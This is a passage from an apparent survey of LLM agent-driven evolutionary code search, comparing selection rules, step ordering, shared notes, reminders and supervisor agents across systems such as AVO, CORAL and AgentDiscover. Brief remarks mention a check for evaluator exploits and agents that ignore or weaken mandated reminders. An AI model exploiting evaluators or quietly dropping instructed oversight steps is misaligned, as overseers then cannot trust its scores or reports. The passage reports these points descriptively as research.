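The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of rule. On the Heilbronn problem, the baseline's average best-of-five score was 24.5% with the smallest model and about 90% with the two larger ones. The models had between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters and are much weaker than those used in the 2026 agent systems. The study covered only three mathematical problems, so the results don't show how the rules would rank on tasks like chip code. OpenEvolve is also only an imitation of AlphaEvolve, whose own archive may work better.

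Gupta and colleagues then asked whether a search could find a suitable harness while it runs. A run's rank at the halfway point predicted its final rank well, with a correlation above 0.7 on 11 of the 12 combinations. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a run's best score so far can never fall. They therefore simulated a policy that starts 12 harnesses and keeps the best five after a quarter of a run, the best two at the halfway point and the best one at three quarters. The computation adds up to that of five complete runs.

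| How the budget of five runs is spent | Average score |
|---|---|
| One harness, chosen at random, run five times | 82.49% |
| The greedy baseline, run five times | 84.35% |
| Five harnesses, chosen at random, run once each | 84.54% |
| Twelve harnesses, cut to five, two and then one | 85.75% |

The policy beat the five uncut harnesses on 11 of the 12 combinations, so the early scores helped, not just the variety. Its average gain over the greedy baseline was 1.4 points, and nearly 90% of that came from the Heilbronn problem, where one of the four models did worse. These figures come from resampling stored runs, not from new runs of the policy.

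### Rules that change during the run

Reallocating compute leaves each harness as it was. AdaEvolve and EvoX change the selection rule within a single search.

AdaEvolve uses what Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe as a prescribed three-level controller. In response to progress, the controller adjusts how much each island explores, how the search divides effort among islands, and what guidance the model receives after a stall, but it can't add new settings.

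EvoX allows more freedom because a model writes the selection rule as code. Liu and colleagues define a search strategy as a procedure that takes the archive and returns one or more parents, an instruction about the kind of change to make, and, optionally, other programs for inspiration. The instruction can ask for a small refinement, ask for a larger redesign, or specify neither. The first strategy samples at random.

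A strategy stays in use for a window of $W$ evaluations. EvoX replaces it if the best score at the end of the window, $s_{\text{end}}$, exceeds the best at the start, $s_{\text{start}}$, by less than a threshold. Either way, it records how well the strategy did:

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1 + s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

The logarithm gives more weight to gains made from a high starting score, where progress is usually harder. A gain of 0.01 from a score of 2.5 counts about three times as much as the same gain from 0.5.

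The model writes the new strategy by modifying a successful earlier one. It also sees other strategies that worked well or that EvoX used when the archive was in a similar state, and a summary of the archive that includes the spread of scores, the time since the last real improvement and how often the search has recently picked each parent. EvoX therefore runs a second evolutionary search, over selection rules, inside the first. The new strategy must pass a validity check before it replaces the old one. If repeated attempts fail, the old one stays. The archive carries over whenever the strategy changes.

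Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task in which a program must filter noise from a signal while balancing accuracy, smoothness, fast response and few false changes of trend. The search improved quickly under a MAP-Elites rule and then stalled. It kept improving under a later strategy that picked parents representing different trade-offs between these goals.

People still choose the window, the threshold and the formula for $J$, and these choices can cause the search to drop a good strategy too early. Progress on hard problems often comes in rare jumps, so a good strategy may show no gain over a short window. EvoX would then record a $J$ of zero and replace the strategy. The model can't give the strategy more time, because it doesn't control when the change happens.

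### Agents that work from an assigned program or note

Vesper's fixed rule picks each parent from one of five islands. With probability 0.7 it draws from the top 20% of programs by score, and with probability 0.3 from the other 80%. An island holds at most five programs, so if the rule applies these shares within an island, it picks that island's best program about 70% of the time. After every 50 completed candidates, each island's best programs spread to its neighbours.

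When the agent queries the archive, it may find a strong program from another island. Ishibashi and colleagues specify that such a program serves only as reference material and cannot become a parent on the agent's island. The agent could presumably still copy much of it into its own program, and the records would still list the assigned parent.

Ishibashi and colleagues compared runs with and without access to the archive and found no clear benefit. With the check for evaluator exploits on, the stronger model's best circle-packing total was 2.6311 with access and 2.6360 without. With the check off, it reached 2.6360 in both conditions. They suggest that reading the archive uses tokens that could have gone to generating more candidates. The cheaper model did produce fewer candidates when it had access, but the stronger model produced more, 568 against 338 in the runs with the check. With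 two runs per condition, these differences could easily be noise.

*AlgoEvo* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed rule to the notes its agent reads. The agent designs algorithms for routing and scheduling, and decides for itself when to read, edit, diagnose or evaluate. After each evaluation it writes an "experience card", which records the situation, the change it made, the resulting gain or loss and the reason for the change, and can also include code. The cards form a tree, as programs do in TTT-Discover.

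When the agent asks for past experience or runs a diagnosis, code selects the card $e$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r(e \mid q) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n(e,q)}}.$$

$\bar r(e \mid q)$ is the average gain credited to the card and to the changes derived from it, only in situations like the present one, $q$. $N$ is the number of visits across the whole tree, and $n(e,q)$ is the number of visits to this card in this situation. The bonus for a card with one visit is about 3.2 times the bonus for a card with ten.

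Fixed code also classifies the state of the search. For example, it reports stagnation after four submissions without improvement, and a bottleneck when one component accounts for more than half of the measured effect on performance. It measures each component's effect by replacing that component alone with one that does nothing and checking how much the result changes.

AlgoEvo rates a card by the average of the outcomes that followed from it, while TTT-Discover would use the best outcome. A line of work with one breakthrough and nine failures would therefore get a mediocre rating under AlgoEvo's rule and an excellent one under TTT-Discover's. However, AlgoEvo's rule has less control over the search, because the selected card is advice that the agent doesn't have to follow.

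*Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) describes MAPE, a system that divides control in the opposite way to Vesper. A model chooses parents from the archive, but every candidate then goes through a small trial to catch errors, a full evaluation, and a diagnosis by another agent, always in that order. The archive also keeps weak designs, so the model can return to any earlier design. A designer can therefore let a model choose the parents or the order of steps without giving it control of both.

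### Agents that query the archive

AgentDiscover has no selection rule in its code. Its archive is a graph database that stores candidates, the ideas behind them, the sessions that produced them, the lessons agents wrote down, and the links between all of these.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed the database so that an agent can reproduce a classical selection rule with one query. For MAP-Elites, the agent queries for the best candidate under each idea. For tree search, it follows the links between parents and offspring and collects the visit counts and scores along each line of descent. The agent can use either result, combine them or ignore both.

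The agent names the ideas as it goes, so nobody has to choose the categories in advance, as they would for an ordinary MAP-Elites grid. The categories can therefore follow the differences that turn out to matter, such as whether circles are arranged in staggered rows or in a ring. But the naming has to be consistent, because if an agent gives one idea three names, the query returns three near-copies.

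The database also reduces how much an agent has to read to choose a program. Every record it reads takes up part of its context, the text the model processes at each call, and adds to the price of every later call. A query returns only the rows the agent requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues contrast this with Meta-Harness, a system whose agent searches files of earlier attempts and reads a median of 82 files per iteration.

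People still influence the choice through instructions. Each session begins with a briefing, generated by fixed queries, that gives the best score so far and the target to beat. The agent must read the most recent lessons before its first candidate. The agent is also instructed to change ideas when improvement levels off, and the server repeats similar advice after submissions. This resembles EvoX's response to a stall, except that here the agent judges whether progress has stalled and can ignore the advice.

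The word "parent" also means something different when an agent chooses which programs to build on. In a fixed pipeline, code picks the parents, so the record of them is correct by construction. Chen and colleagues observe that AVO's agent often compares several earlier versions within one step, so there is no single obvious parent. AgentDiscover records its agent's declared parents as claims and separately logs which candidates the agent retrieved. A tree-search query that follows the declared links will be inaccurate wherever those declarations are.

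### Whether an agent chooses better than a rule

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off as one between explicit and implicit control. A fixed procedure follows explicit rules for choosing programs, but it is rigid. An agent is flexible, but its method exists only in how it responds to its context, and it can drift over a long run. For example, anyone can calculate the chance that FunSearch will choose a given cluster next, but there is no equivalent calculation for an agent that has just read 20 database rows and its own notes.

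AEvo adds a second agent that edits the search method but not the candidates. After each edit, the search runs for a number of attempts before the second agent intervenes again. When the search is a fixed procedure, the second agent can rewrite the selection rule directly. When another agent runs the search, there is no rule to rewrite, so the second agent edits that agent's goals, notes and tools, with no guarantee that its choices will improve.

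Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, argue that agents that choose step by step tend to favour familiar or leading candidates. They cite SwarmResearch, where one agent divides work among several lines of search. That agent stayed close to greedy even when prompted to do otherwise. In Organon, the agent instead writes an explicit rule for choosing parents. It starts by drawing parents by score, decides how many attempts to make under the current rule, and then reviews the history. If most attempts have gone to one family of programs for little gain, the agent can write a new rule that gives other families more weight, and withdraw it later if it doesn't help. Unlike in EvoX, the agent decides when to revise the rule, and it can also revise the tools it uses to judge the search.

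A greedy tendency may do less harm than this argument implies, since no rule that Gupta and colleagues tested reliably beat a purely greedy one. But they ran the greedy rule five separate times and kept the best result, so a run that got stuck mattered little. An agent that does a single long run has no other runs to fall back on if it gets stuck.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues see the same study as a reason to let the agent choose. They argue that if no fixed rule suits every problem, the choice should be made by a model that can draw on many rules and track the search's progress. They add that a stronger model can improve only the candidates under a fixed rule, but can also improve the search when it acts as an agent. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method is best when averaged over all possible problems. Those theorems apply to an agent's method too,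 so the argument holds only if agents can identify which strategy suits their problem.

Gupta and colleagues' study can't support that assumption, because all 30 harnesses were fixed and no agent took part. The gain from reallocating compute shows that adapting during a run can help, but a few lines of code that compared scores handled the reallocation.

AgentDiscover's results don't settle the question either. Its agent also runs experiments, writes tools and corrects its own mistakes, any of which could explain a better score. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say they have not analysed which search strategies their agents use, so the agents may be rediscovering MAP-Elites, inventing something new or mostly returning to the best program so far. Researchers should be able to find out from the retrieval logs and declared parents. To measure the value of the choice itself, they would have to give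 the same agent the same tools, evaluator and budget, and vary only whether the agent or a fixed rule picks the program it starts from.

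## Deciding what happens next: an agent that edits, tests and commits in its own order

Once AlphaEvolve has a program to build on, it always gets one reply from the model and runs one evaluation. In NVIDIA's AVO, the agent chooses the order of its steps and can read, edit, measure and start again many times before it adds a version to the archive.

### Inside one AVO step

AVO's main task is to speed up a kernel, a program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip. Within a single step, the agent can:

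- read earlier versions of the kernel and their scores
- look things up in the chip's documentation
- edit the code and compile it
- call the scoring function, which checks the kernel's results and measures its speed
- profile the kernel, which means measuring where it spends its time and which parts of the chip sit idle
- work out why an attempt failed, and revise it
- commit the result as a new version.

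The agent, rather than fixed code, decides the order of these actions and how often each one happens. If a version doesn't compile, the agent can correct the error at once. If a version is correct but slow, a profile might show that some threads spend most of their time waiting for others. The agent can then go back to the documentation or to an older version. It can also combine ideas from several older kernels. Chen and colleagues compare this to crossover, the evolutionary operation that mixes two parents, except that the agent recombines the mechanisms rather than the text of the code.

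Within an AVO step, the agent can make a change that breaks the kernel, make another that repairs it, and only then compare the result with the best version so far. The intermediate versions don't have to score well, or even run, unlike those in a fixed pipeline.

### The rule for keeping a version

AVO keeps a new version only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best so far. Chen and colleagues describe plateaus in their main run, where successive versions refined details without measurably changing the speed. A rule that required each version to be faster would have discarded them, and later gains may have built on some of them.

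The AVO formulas place this rule in the update step, outside the agent, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether code or the agent enforces it. An NVIDIA post from August 2026 lists what to commit among the agent's own decisions and mentions no separate check. If code enforces the rule, a wrong or slower kernel can enter the lineage only when the tests miss the problem. If the agent enforces it, the rule is only an instruction, and the lineage's reliability depends on the agent consistently running the full tests and reading the results correctly.

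*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent submits a program by calling a commit tool. The framework then runs the evaluator and records the result, even if the program failed. The agent decides when to submit but doesn't control what the framework records.

### LoongFlow's fixed sequence

LoongFlow, a Baidu system, shows how much a pipeline can ask of a model while still fixing the order of steps. Wan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *LoongFlow*, give pseudocode in which every round runs as follows:

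1. Code selects a parent from one island's archive.
2. A planner reads the parent, along with the plans and summaries of its ancestors, and writes a plan in plain language.
3. An executor turns the plan into a program.
4. A quick check rejects programs with basic errors.
5. The evaluator scores the program.
6. A summariser compares the plan with the result and writes advice for later rounds.
7. Code stores the program with its score and summary.

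The planner, executor and summariser are all language model calls with different instructions. The executor has some freedom. It can write the program in one reply or over several turns, and it can fix small mistakes, such as a typo or a failed import, before the program goes to the evaluator.

But the plan always comes before the code, and the summary after the score. Suppose the plan for a circle-packing program is to enlarge the circles one at a time, and the executor's first test shows that the starting layout leaves no room for this. The executor can repair the code, but a new plan has to wait for a later round. AVO's agent could drop the plan immediately. The fixed order also loses some information, because in the pseudocode a program that fails the quick check never reaches the summariser, so the next planner gets no advice from that failure.

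A fixed sequence makes it easy to find out what each stage contributes, because researchers can remove one and run the rest. Wan and colleagues did this on circle packing. Without the planner, scores stalled below 0.96 on their scale, and the average time to reach the best solution rose from 9.67 to 14.67 hours. Without the summariser, one run lasted 35 hours without passing 0.95. The complete system, LoongFlow, reached 0.99 in all three of its runs, after an average of 258 evaluations. OpenEvolve reached 0.99 in one run of three, after 783. Three runs are too few for a precise comparison, and counting evaluations favours LoongFlow, which makes at least three model calls for each one. Still, the results suggest that planning and reflection can help even when the model doesn't control when they happen.

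*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrias, which falls between a fixed pipeline and a self-directed agent. Code picks the parent and a private evaluator gives the score, but a coding agent builds, tests and repairs the program in any order it chooses.

### Seven days on one kernel

For AVO's main run, Chen and colleagues chose attention, the operation a language model uses to calculate how much each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text matters to each other token. In causal attention, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, while in non-causal attention it can draw on the whole text. Attention takes up much of the computing time in large AI models, and experts had already spent months tuning the two kernels that AVO had to beat. One comes from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of deep learning operations, and the other is the open-source FlashAttention-4.

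The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ran for seven days on NVIDIA's B200 chips. It tried at least 500 directions, about one every 20 minutes, and committed 40 versions, about one every four hours. The lineage therefore leaves out most of what the agent tried. The score covered texts of four lengths, from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with both causal and non-causal attention.

The resulting kernels were up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, but there was no clear gain on shorter texts with non-causal attention.

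Small margins like these also depend on the machine. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison, replacing their own measurements of both rivals with the speeds that FlashAttention-4's designers had published. AVO was then ahead in every configuration, including the short non-causal ones, but its largest lead over FlashAttention-4 fell to 8.8%. Driver versions, temperature and clock speed can all cause such differences. Measuring every kernel on one machine is fairer, but the difference between the two comparisons suggests that a lead of 1 or 2% doesn't mean much.

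A more serious worry is that the agent might have tuned its kernel to the eight configurations in the score. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the kernel on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and masking, most of which the search had not used. The kernel was faster than cuDNN on 68 of them and FlashAttention-4 on 74, with average gains of 10% and 3% respectively. Its lead over cuDNN was greatest on very long texts in large batches, where it exceeded 20%. The agent needed only 30 more minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory by sharing some of the data. The adapted kernel beat cuDNN by up to 7.0% and FlashAttention-4 by up to 9.3%.

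### A change that adds work and saves time

The largest gain that Chen and colleagues attribute to a single change came in version 20. The change involved a correction that attention kernels make while adding up their results.

For each word, the kernel calculates a score against every other word. It turns each score $s$ into a weight by dividing $e^s$ by the sum of these exponentials. The weights determine how much information the word takes from each of the others. Because $e^s$ quickly becomes too large for the chip's number format, the kernel first subtracts the highest score from every score. This doesn't change the weights, since it scales each exponential and their sum by the same factor.

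The difficulty is that the kernel works through the text in blocks, so it doesn't know the highest score in advance. If a new block contains a higher one, the kernel has to rescale everything it has added up so far:

$$O_{\text{new}} = e^{\,m_{\text{old}}-m_{\text{new}}}\,O_{\text{old}} + \sum_j e^{\,s_j-m_{\text{new}}}\,v_j.$$

$O$ is the running result, $m$ is the highest score so far, and $s_j$ and $v_j$ are the score and the data for each word in the new block. If $m$ rises from 2 to 4, the kernel multiplies the old result by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. If the highest score in the next block is only 3, $m$ stays at 4 and the factor is $e^0 = 1$, so rescaling would not change the result.

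Version 19 avoided these pointless multiplications by checking whether any thread in a group needed to rescale, and skipping the step if none did. But the threads in a group run in step, so the whole group had to synchronise for the check at every block. The check also forced the kernel to use a slow type of memory fence, an instruction that stops the threads until all their pending writes have finished.

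Version 20 removes the check and always multiplies, using a factor of 1 when the highest score hasn't changed. All the threads now follow the same path, so the agent could safely switch to a lighter fence that keeps the writes in order without stopping the threads. The two changes made the kernel 8.1% faster on non-causal attention and 1.6% faster on causal attention. The causal gain is smaller because the agent kept the old check for blocks that contain hidden words.

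Timing on the chip shows that the check in version 19 took longer than the multiplications it avoided. Someone who only read the code might well reject version 20, because it does more arithmetic. The lighter fence is also safe only once the check is gone. In a fixed pipeline, the model would have to make both changes correctly in one untested reply, or the archive would have to keep a version with only the check removed. Chen and colleagues measured the two changes together, so we can't tell whether that intermediate version would have scored well enough to be kept. AVO's agent could continue from it whatever it scored.

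Profiling played a clearer part in version 33. Registers are a chip's fastest storage, and the kernel must divide a fixed number among its thread groups. Version 32 divided them as FlashAttention-4 does. A profile showed that the groups responsible for rescaling had run out of registers and were moving values to slower memory, while the groups that calculate the weights had registers to spare. The agent moved a few registers to the rescaling groups, which added 2.1% to the speed of non-causal attention and almost nothing to that of causal attention. A speed score alone would not have shown which groups were short of registers. The shortage mattered more because, since version 30, the rescaling groups had been working at the same time as one of the large matrix multiplications, and any delay in them held up the whole kernel.

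Human designers have found other ways to deal with rescaling. *FlashAttention-4*, the designers' account of that kernel, describes a rule that rescales only when the highest score rises by more than a set threshold, and corrects for smaller differences in the final division. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, removed rescaling from non-causal attention altogether. Their kernel subtracts a number fixed in advance instead of the highest score, which works as long as the scores stay within a certain range. With this and several other changes, it ran 13.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 on non-causal attention, but 1.5% slower on causal attention. Chen and colleagues used a different set of configurations, so the two results can't be used to rank the kernels. But AVO clearly hadn't exhausted the possibilities,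 and Chen and colleagues say that it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

### How much testing before submission adds

AVO's kernels show what an agent can do with test results, but not how much those results help. Qu and colleagues found that when CORAL's agents ran a candidate locally before submitting it, the candidate was more likely to be an improvement. The link was strongest for compiled code, where a local run often catches a compilation failure before it uses up an official evaluation. But this is only a correlation, and the agents may have tested more carefully when they already had a promising idea.

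Peng and colleagues directly tested the effect of letting agents run their own experiments. Their system, AgenticEvolve, has three islands, each run by one long-lived agent that can carry out up to ten experiments of its own design between submissions. They compared it with a version that lacked the experiment tool but was otherwise identical, including the number of submissions. They ran each version five times with each of three inexpensive models.

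One task was FunSearch's bin-packing problem. The table shows how many more bins the final rules used than a theoretical minimum. Every run started from the "best fit" rule, which used 6.55% more bins than that minimum.

| Model | With experiments | Without experiments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% | 5.54% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% | 6.30% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% | 5.98% |

The agents couldn't see the instances the evaluator used, so they had to generate their own. In one run, the agent simulated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps too small for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin with a given amount of room left would eventually waste, built a new packing rule from these estimates, and tuned the rule on its own sequences before making its first submission.

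Experiments also improved the average result on the other task, a scheduling problem, with all three models, although the difference with GLM could easily be chance. Experiments made runs several times more expensive, but agents that ran them still did better at bin packing for the same money. On the scheduling problem, agents without experiments made cheap early progress, and agents with experiments caught up only after spending about as much as a complete run without experiments costs, or more.

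In a further test, the agents had to recover known equations from data. One equation describes a population whose growth rate rises and falls periodically, and the evaluator's automatic fitting kept settling on the wrong frequency. The agents with experiments tried many frequencies in their own workspace, and two of the three found the exact equation with their first submission. Without experiments, an agent had to use official submissions to try frequencies, and succeeded on the 107th. Over twelve equations, AgenticEvolve recovered eleven with experiments and six without, at about half the cost. Peng and colleagues ran each version only once per equation and haven't tested stronger models, which might need experiments less or make better use of them.

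### Eight lineages that share results

AVO's main run followed a single lineage, with no islands or other population structure. Chen and colleagues did a preliminary study to test whether sharing between lineages would help. They ran eight separate copies of AVO for 32 hours on each of three attention tasks, and compared their best result with the best from eight copies that exchanged kernels and measurements every four hours. Both groups had the same model, prompts, chips and total computing budget. The table gives running times in microseconds, so lower is better.

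| Task | Best of eight isolated lineages | Eight lineages that shared results | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention, generating text | 15.54 | 14.65 | 5.7% |
| Latent attention, generating text | 20.58 | 17.98 | 12.6% |
| Latent attention, reading the prompt | 32.90 | 31.57 | 4.0% |

The best of eight isolated runs is a demanding baseline, because the isolated group also had eight chances to get lucky. But the study covers only three tasks and didn't repeat the whole experiment, so it can't show how much the results would vary. Extra runs and extra time may also bring larger gains than sharing does. In a separate test on the first task, one AVO run reached 18.39 microseconds in 24 hours, and the best of the eight longer, isolated runs was 15% faster than that without any sharing.

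AgenticEvolve also shows each agent some of the best programs from neighbouring islands at fixed intervals, and the agent decides whether to read them. The agents read about a quarter of the programs offered, and could also look up any other program in the archive. Of the 215 submissions that followed a look at another island's program, 169 improved the island's best score and 29 improved the best score of the whole run. Peng and colleagues didn't test the system without these exchanges, so AVO's small study is more direct evidence that population structure can still help when an agent runs each lineage.

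## Keeping a long-running agent on course

A fixed pipeline follows the same procedure throughout a run, even if it stops making progress. FunSearch, for example, picks parents with the same formula after a million programs as after ten. An agent can stray from its procedure because it works from its context, which fills up over hours or days with old code, error messages and abandoned plans.

A long context makes each call more expensive. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, it also makes the agent more likely to lose track of the task, and the agent's earlier reasoning makes it harder to switch to a new idea. Chen and colleagues saw AVO's agent get stuck when it fixed one compilation error only to expose another, alternated between fast kernels that gave wrong answers and correct ones that were slow, or made changes that used up the chip's registers.

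Agents can also stop too soon. Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents up to 100 rounds on a programming exercise from Anthropic, in which the goal is to make a kernel for a simulated chip finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The prompts encouraged a long search, but OpenAI's Codex found its best version, at 1,667 cycles, in round 4. AEvo, with its second agent revising the first one's instructions, used the same model and reached 1,138 cycles in round 99. (The experiment also ended any run that went 25 rounds without improvement, so Codex had limited time to recover.)

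Designers have responded by putting some fixed structure back around the agent. Their mechanisms differ in what triggers them and who writes the content.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who writes the content |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL's reminders | Code, after a set number of evaluations | People; agents can add their own |
| AgentDiscover's messages | Code, after every submission | Code, from a template |
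| AgentDiscover's restarts | The agent, or code at a set limit | The old agent leaves a lesson for the new one |
| AgentDiscover's guidance | Code, between sessions | A second agent |
| AVO's self-supervision | An automatic check for stalls | A supervisor |
| AEvo's edits | A second agent, which decides how long the search runs between edits | The same second agent |
| EvoTrias's new directions | Code, after a stall | A separate agent |

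### CORAL's shared memory

CORAL's memory is a set of folders that every agent can read. Code writes one record for each official attempt, with its score, its parent, the evaluator's feedback and the agent's description of the change. The agents write notes, which are text files of observations, and skills, which describe reusable methods and can include scripts for other agents to run.

Qu and colleagues include a note from a four-agent run on Anthropic's kernel task. An agent had moved one operation from the chip's vector units to its ordinary arithmetic units, which cut the cycle count from 1,187 to 1,181. The note records why this worked, why the same change one level down in the program's search tree made things worse, and what to try next. An agent that reads it can skip the failed variant. On another task, packing irregular shapes into a grid, the agents kept a folder of approaches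 that had never worked.

To measure the value of this knowledge, the researchers stopped a single agent from creating notes and skills. Its best result on the kernel task worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601, and its scores fell by 3 to 4% on the packing problem and a task about scheduling database transactions. Since only one agent was running, the notes must have helped by preserving its own findings, not by passing them to others.

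The memory seems to matter most on hard problems. On the kernel task, 55% of attempts in which the agent had read notes or skills set a new best score, compared with 43% of all attempts. On the standard mathematical and systems tasks, the figures were 26% and 24%. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the ablation.

### CORAL's reminders

Agents that can take notes don't always do so, and they can spend a long time on small adjustments. CORAL therefore has a manager program that checks for new attempts every five seconds and sends reminders on a schedule:

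- After every evaluation, the agent must write a note about what changed the score, what was surprising and what to try next.
- After every ten evaluations across all agents, it must combine related notes, list contradictions and open questions, and turn reliable methods into skills.
- After five evaluations in a row without improving its own best score, it must find out why progress stopped and try a fundamentally different approach.

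To deliver a reminder, the manager interrupts the agent, saves its session and resumes it with the latest result and the reminder added to its context. The manager also restarts any agent whose process ends unexpectedly, for example when it reaches its turn limit.

The third reminder also sends the agent back to the highest-scoring attempt to start the new approach from there, and requires at least two or three evaluations of that approach. The agent therefore changes its idea but chooses its starting program greedily, which may work poorly if the new idea needs a different kind of starting point.

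Agents can change how often reminders arrive, add new ones and delete the one that tells them to change direction. They can't delete the other two, which Qu and colleagues protect so that agents always record some of what they learn. But an agent can still make these two less frequent. In Qu and colleagues' example, an agent asks for the first reminder after every three evaluations instead of every one.

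Agents also don't always follow reminders. On the standard tasks, they created only about one reusable note or skill per 20 attempts, even though the default schedule calls for a note after every attempt. Some agents may have updated existing notes or written ones too slight to count. Code can guarantee that an agent receives a reminder, but not that it produces anything useful in response.

Nobody has measured what the reminders contribute on their own. The experiment without notes and skills comes closest, because it also left the first two reminders with little purpose.

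### Who checks the notes

Ai and colleagues object that CORAL lets a lesson from one attempt go straight into the memory that every agent reads. Suppose an agent tries staggered rows in the circle-packing task, makes a programming mistake and writes that staggered rows don't work. Other agents may then avoid a good idea because of one bad test.

In EvoTrias, code decides when an agent writes a note. It requests one when a candidate scores much better or worse than its parent, when an agent repairs a failed program, or when an attempt fails permanently. It requests none during the first ten attempts, when scores vary the most. In each note, the agent must give its evidence, its confidence and the conditions under which the lesson applies.

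This filters out notes about changes too small to mean much, but the code checks a note's format, not its reasoning. In a run that Ai and colleagues reproduce, several notes include a warning that the attempt changed more than one thing, so the change credited with the result may not have caused it. Such warnings help only if later agents take them into account.

Even so, EvoTrias did better with notes than without them. Over three runs of circle packing, removing the notes lowered the average total from 2.6348 to 2.6122 and raised the standard deviation from 0.0019 to 0.0264. The notes seem to have prevented some poor runs, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

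### Messages and restarts in AgentDiscover

After each submission, AgentDiscover sends the agent a message with the score, the agent's own prediction, the distance to the target and the time left. Code writes the whole message from a template, including the advice to change ideas, without using a model. The message comes back as the result of the submission, so the server doesn't have to interrupt the session the way CORAL's manager does.

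From the fifth candidate onwards, the message can also warn that continuing will probably cost more than starting again. Suppose the context has grown to 200,000 tokens, a new session would start with 20,000, and text the model has recently processed costs a tenth of the normal price. Ten more calls in the old session would cost as much as 200,000 tokens at full price. In a new session, the first call would cost as much as 20,000 full-price tokens and the next nine as much as 2,000 each, for a total of 38,000. These figures leave out any new text. The saving shrinks if the new agent has to read a lot to catch up, but AgentDiscover's searchable database keeps that reading short.

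The agent can end its session when it has run out of ideas or when its context has become too expensive. Before it ends the session, it writes a lesson for later agents that also covers experiments that never became candidates. Code also caps each session at 5 to 25 candidates, depending on the task, and at a fixed number of hours. An agent that reaches the candidate limit can still write its lesson, but one that runs out of time can't. The next agent starts with the same database, tools and working files, but without the old conversation in its context.

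When an agent stalls, CORAL tells the same agent to think differently while its earlier reasoning remains in the context, whereas AgentDiscover uses a fresh agent without that reasoning. Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect a fresh agent to produce new ideas more reliably, but they didn't compare the two approaches with everything else held equal.

After more than five candidates without progress, a restart was followed by more frequent and larger improvements. In one run, on a task about copying data cheaply between cloud providers, every improvement came right after a restart. But the agents often chose when to restart, so the sessions that ended may have differed from those that continued. Restarting stalled sessions at random would better test whether restarts help.

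### An agent that advises the next agent

Between sessions, AgentDiscover can also run a second agent, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the meta agent. It reads the transcripts of earlier sessions, including the search agent's reasoning, and compares them with the scores that followed. It then writes a strategy that goes into the next session's instructions. It can also leave short guides, save useful database queries and record its judgement of each session.

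The second agent can't see the candidate programs or the evaluator. Its instructions are to advise on how to search and let the search agent choose what to try next. For instance, it could warn that past sessions used too many submissions on fine-tuning, but it isn't supposed to recommend a particular algorithm.

The best evidence on guidance comes from an experiment with paired runs. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran the transaction scheduling task five times without guidance and copied each run after its first, second and third sessions, which gave 15 copies, or forks. In each fork, the second agent wrote guidance once, and the search continued for two more sessions of up to ten candidates. The original run continued from the same point without guidance. Both versions had the same history and started a new session, so the comparison separates the effect of guidance from the effect of a restart.

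| Result | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the previous best within two candidates | 73% | 33% |
| Beat the previous best within ten candidates | 87% | 53% |
| Median score of all new candidates | 0.832 | 0.801 |

Guidance produced quick progress more reliably than a better final result. The guided search beat the previous best within two candidates in 11 of 15 forks, compared with 5 of 15 for the unguided search. After both sessions, the guided search had the higher best score in 10 pairs, tied in 2, and trailed in 3.

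The forks all come from five runs of one task, so they are not 15 independent tests. The search agent used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and received advice from a stronger one. The adviser is Claude Opus 4.6 in the paper's text but Claude Sonnet 5 in its table of settings. Some of the benefit may come from consulting a better model at extra cost, and a strong agent might gain less from advice written by its own model. In most of AgentDiscover's main experiments, the search agent and the adviser used the same model, but those experiments had no matching runs without guidance.

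### AVO's supervisor

AVO's self-supervision mechanism intervenes only when the agent has exhausted its current line of work or keeps making edits that don't improve the score. It then reviews the whole run and suggests several new directions. Chen and colleagues don't specify which model carries out the review or how AVO detects these conditions, so its trigger is harder to examine than CORAL's simple count of five failed evaluations.

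They tested how much the mechanism contributes by removing it and running the search again for 24 hours on two tasks. In a separate run, they removed the reference documents instead. The table gives the running time of the best kernel in microseconds, so lower is better. Mixture of experts is an operation for models in which each token uses only part of the network.

| Version | Grouped-query attention | Mixture of experts |
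|---|---|---|
| Complete AVO | 18.39 | 327.16 |
| Without self-supervision | 34.57 | 484.01 |
| Without reference documents | 18.84 | 373.69 |

Without self-supervision, the kernels took 88% longer to run on the first task and 48% longer on the second. Without the documents, they took 2% and 14% longer. The agent still had its tools, archive and evaluator in every version, so being able to edit and test freely wasn't enough to keep it improving.

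Chen and colleagues report a single figure for each version of each task, so the 2% difference could easily be chance, but the losses from removing self-supervision are much larger. The test doesn't show why the mechanism helps. The benefit could come from the suggestions themselves or from interrupting an unproductive line of work, in which case a fixed timer might do nearly as well.

Fixed pipelines also use a second model when the search stalls. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), code measures progress on every island and calls a separate model when progress on all of them falls below a set threshold. The model reviews recent failures and suggests broad changes of method, such as replacing a greedy algorithm with dynamic programming. The code adds a suggestion to later prompts and switches to another if it doesn't help. People can read the exact rule that triggers the advice, and the advice always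 reaches the model that writes candidates.

### Code, the agent or a second model

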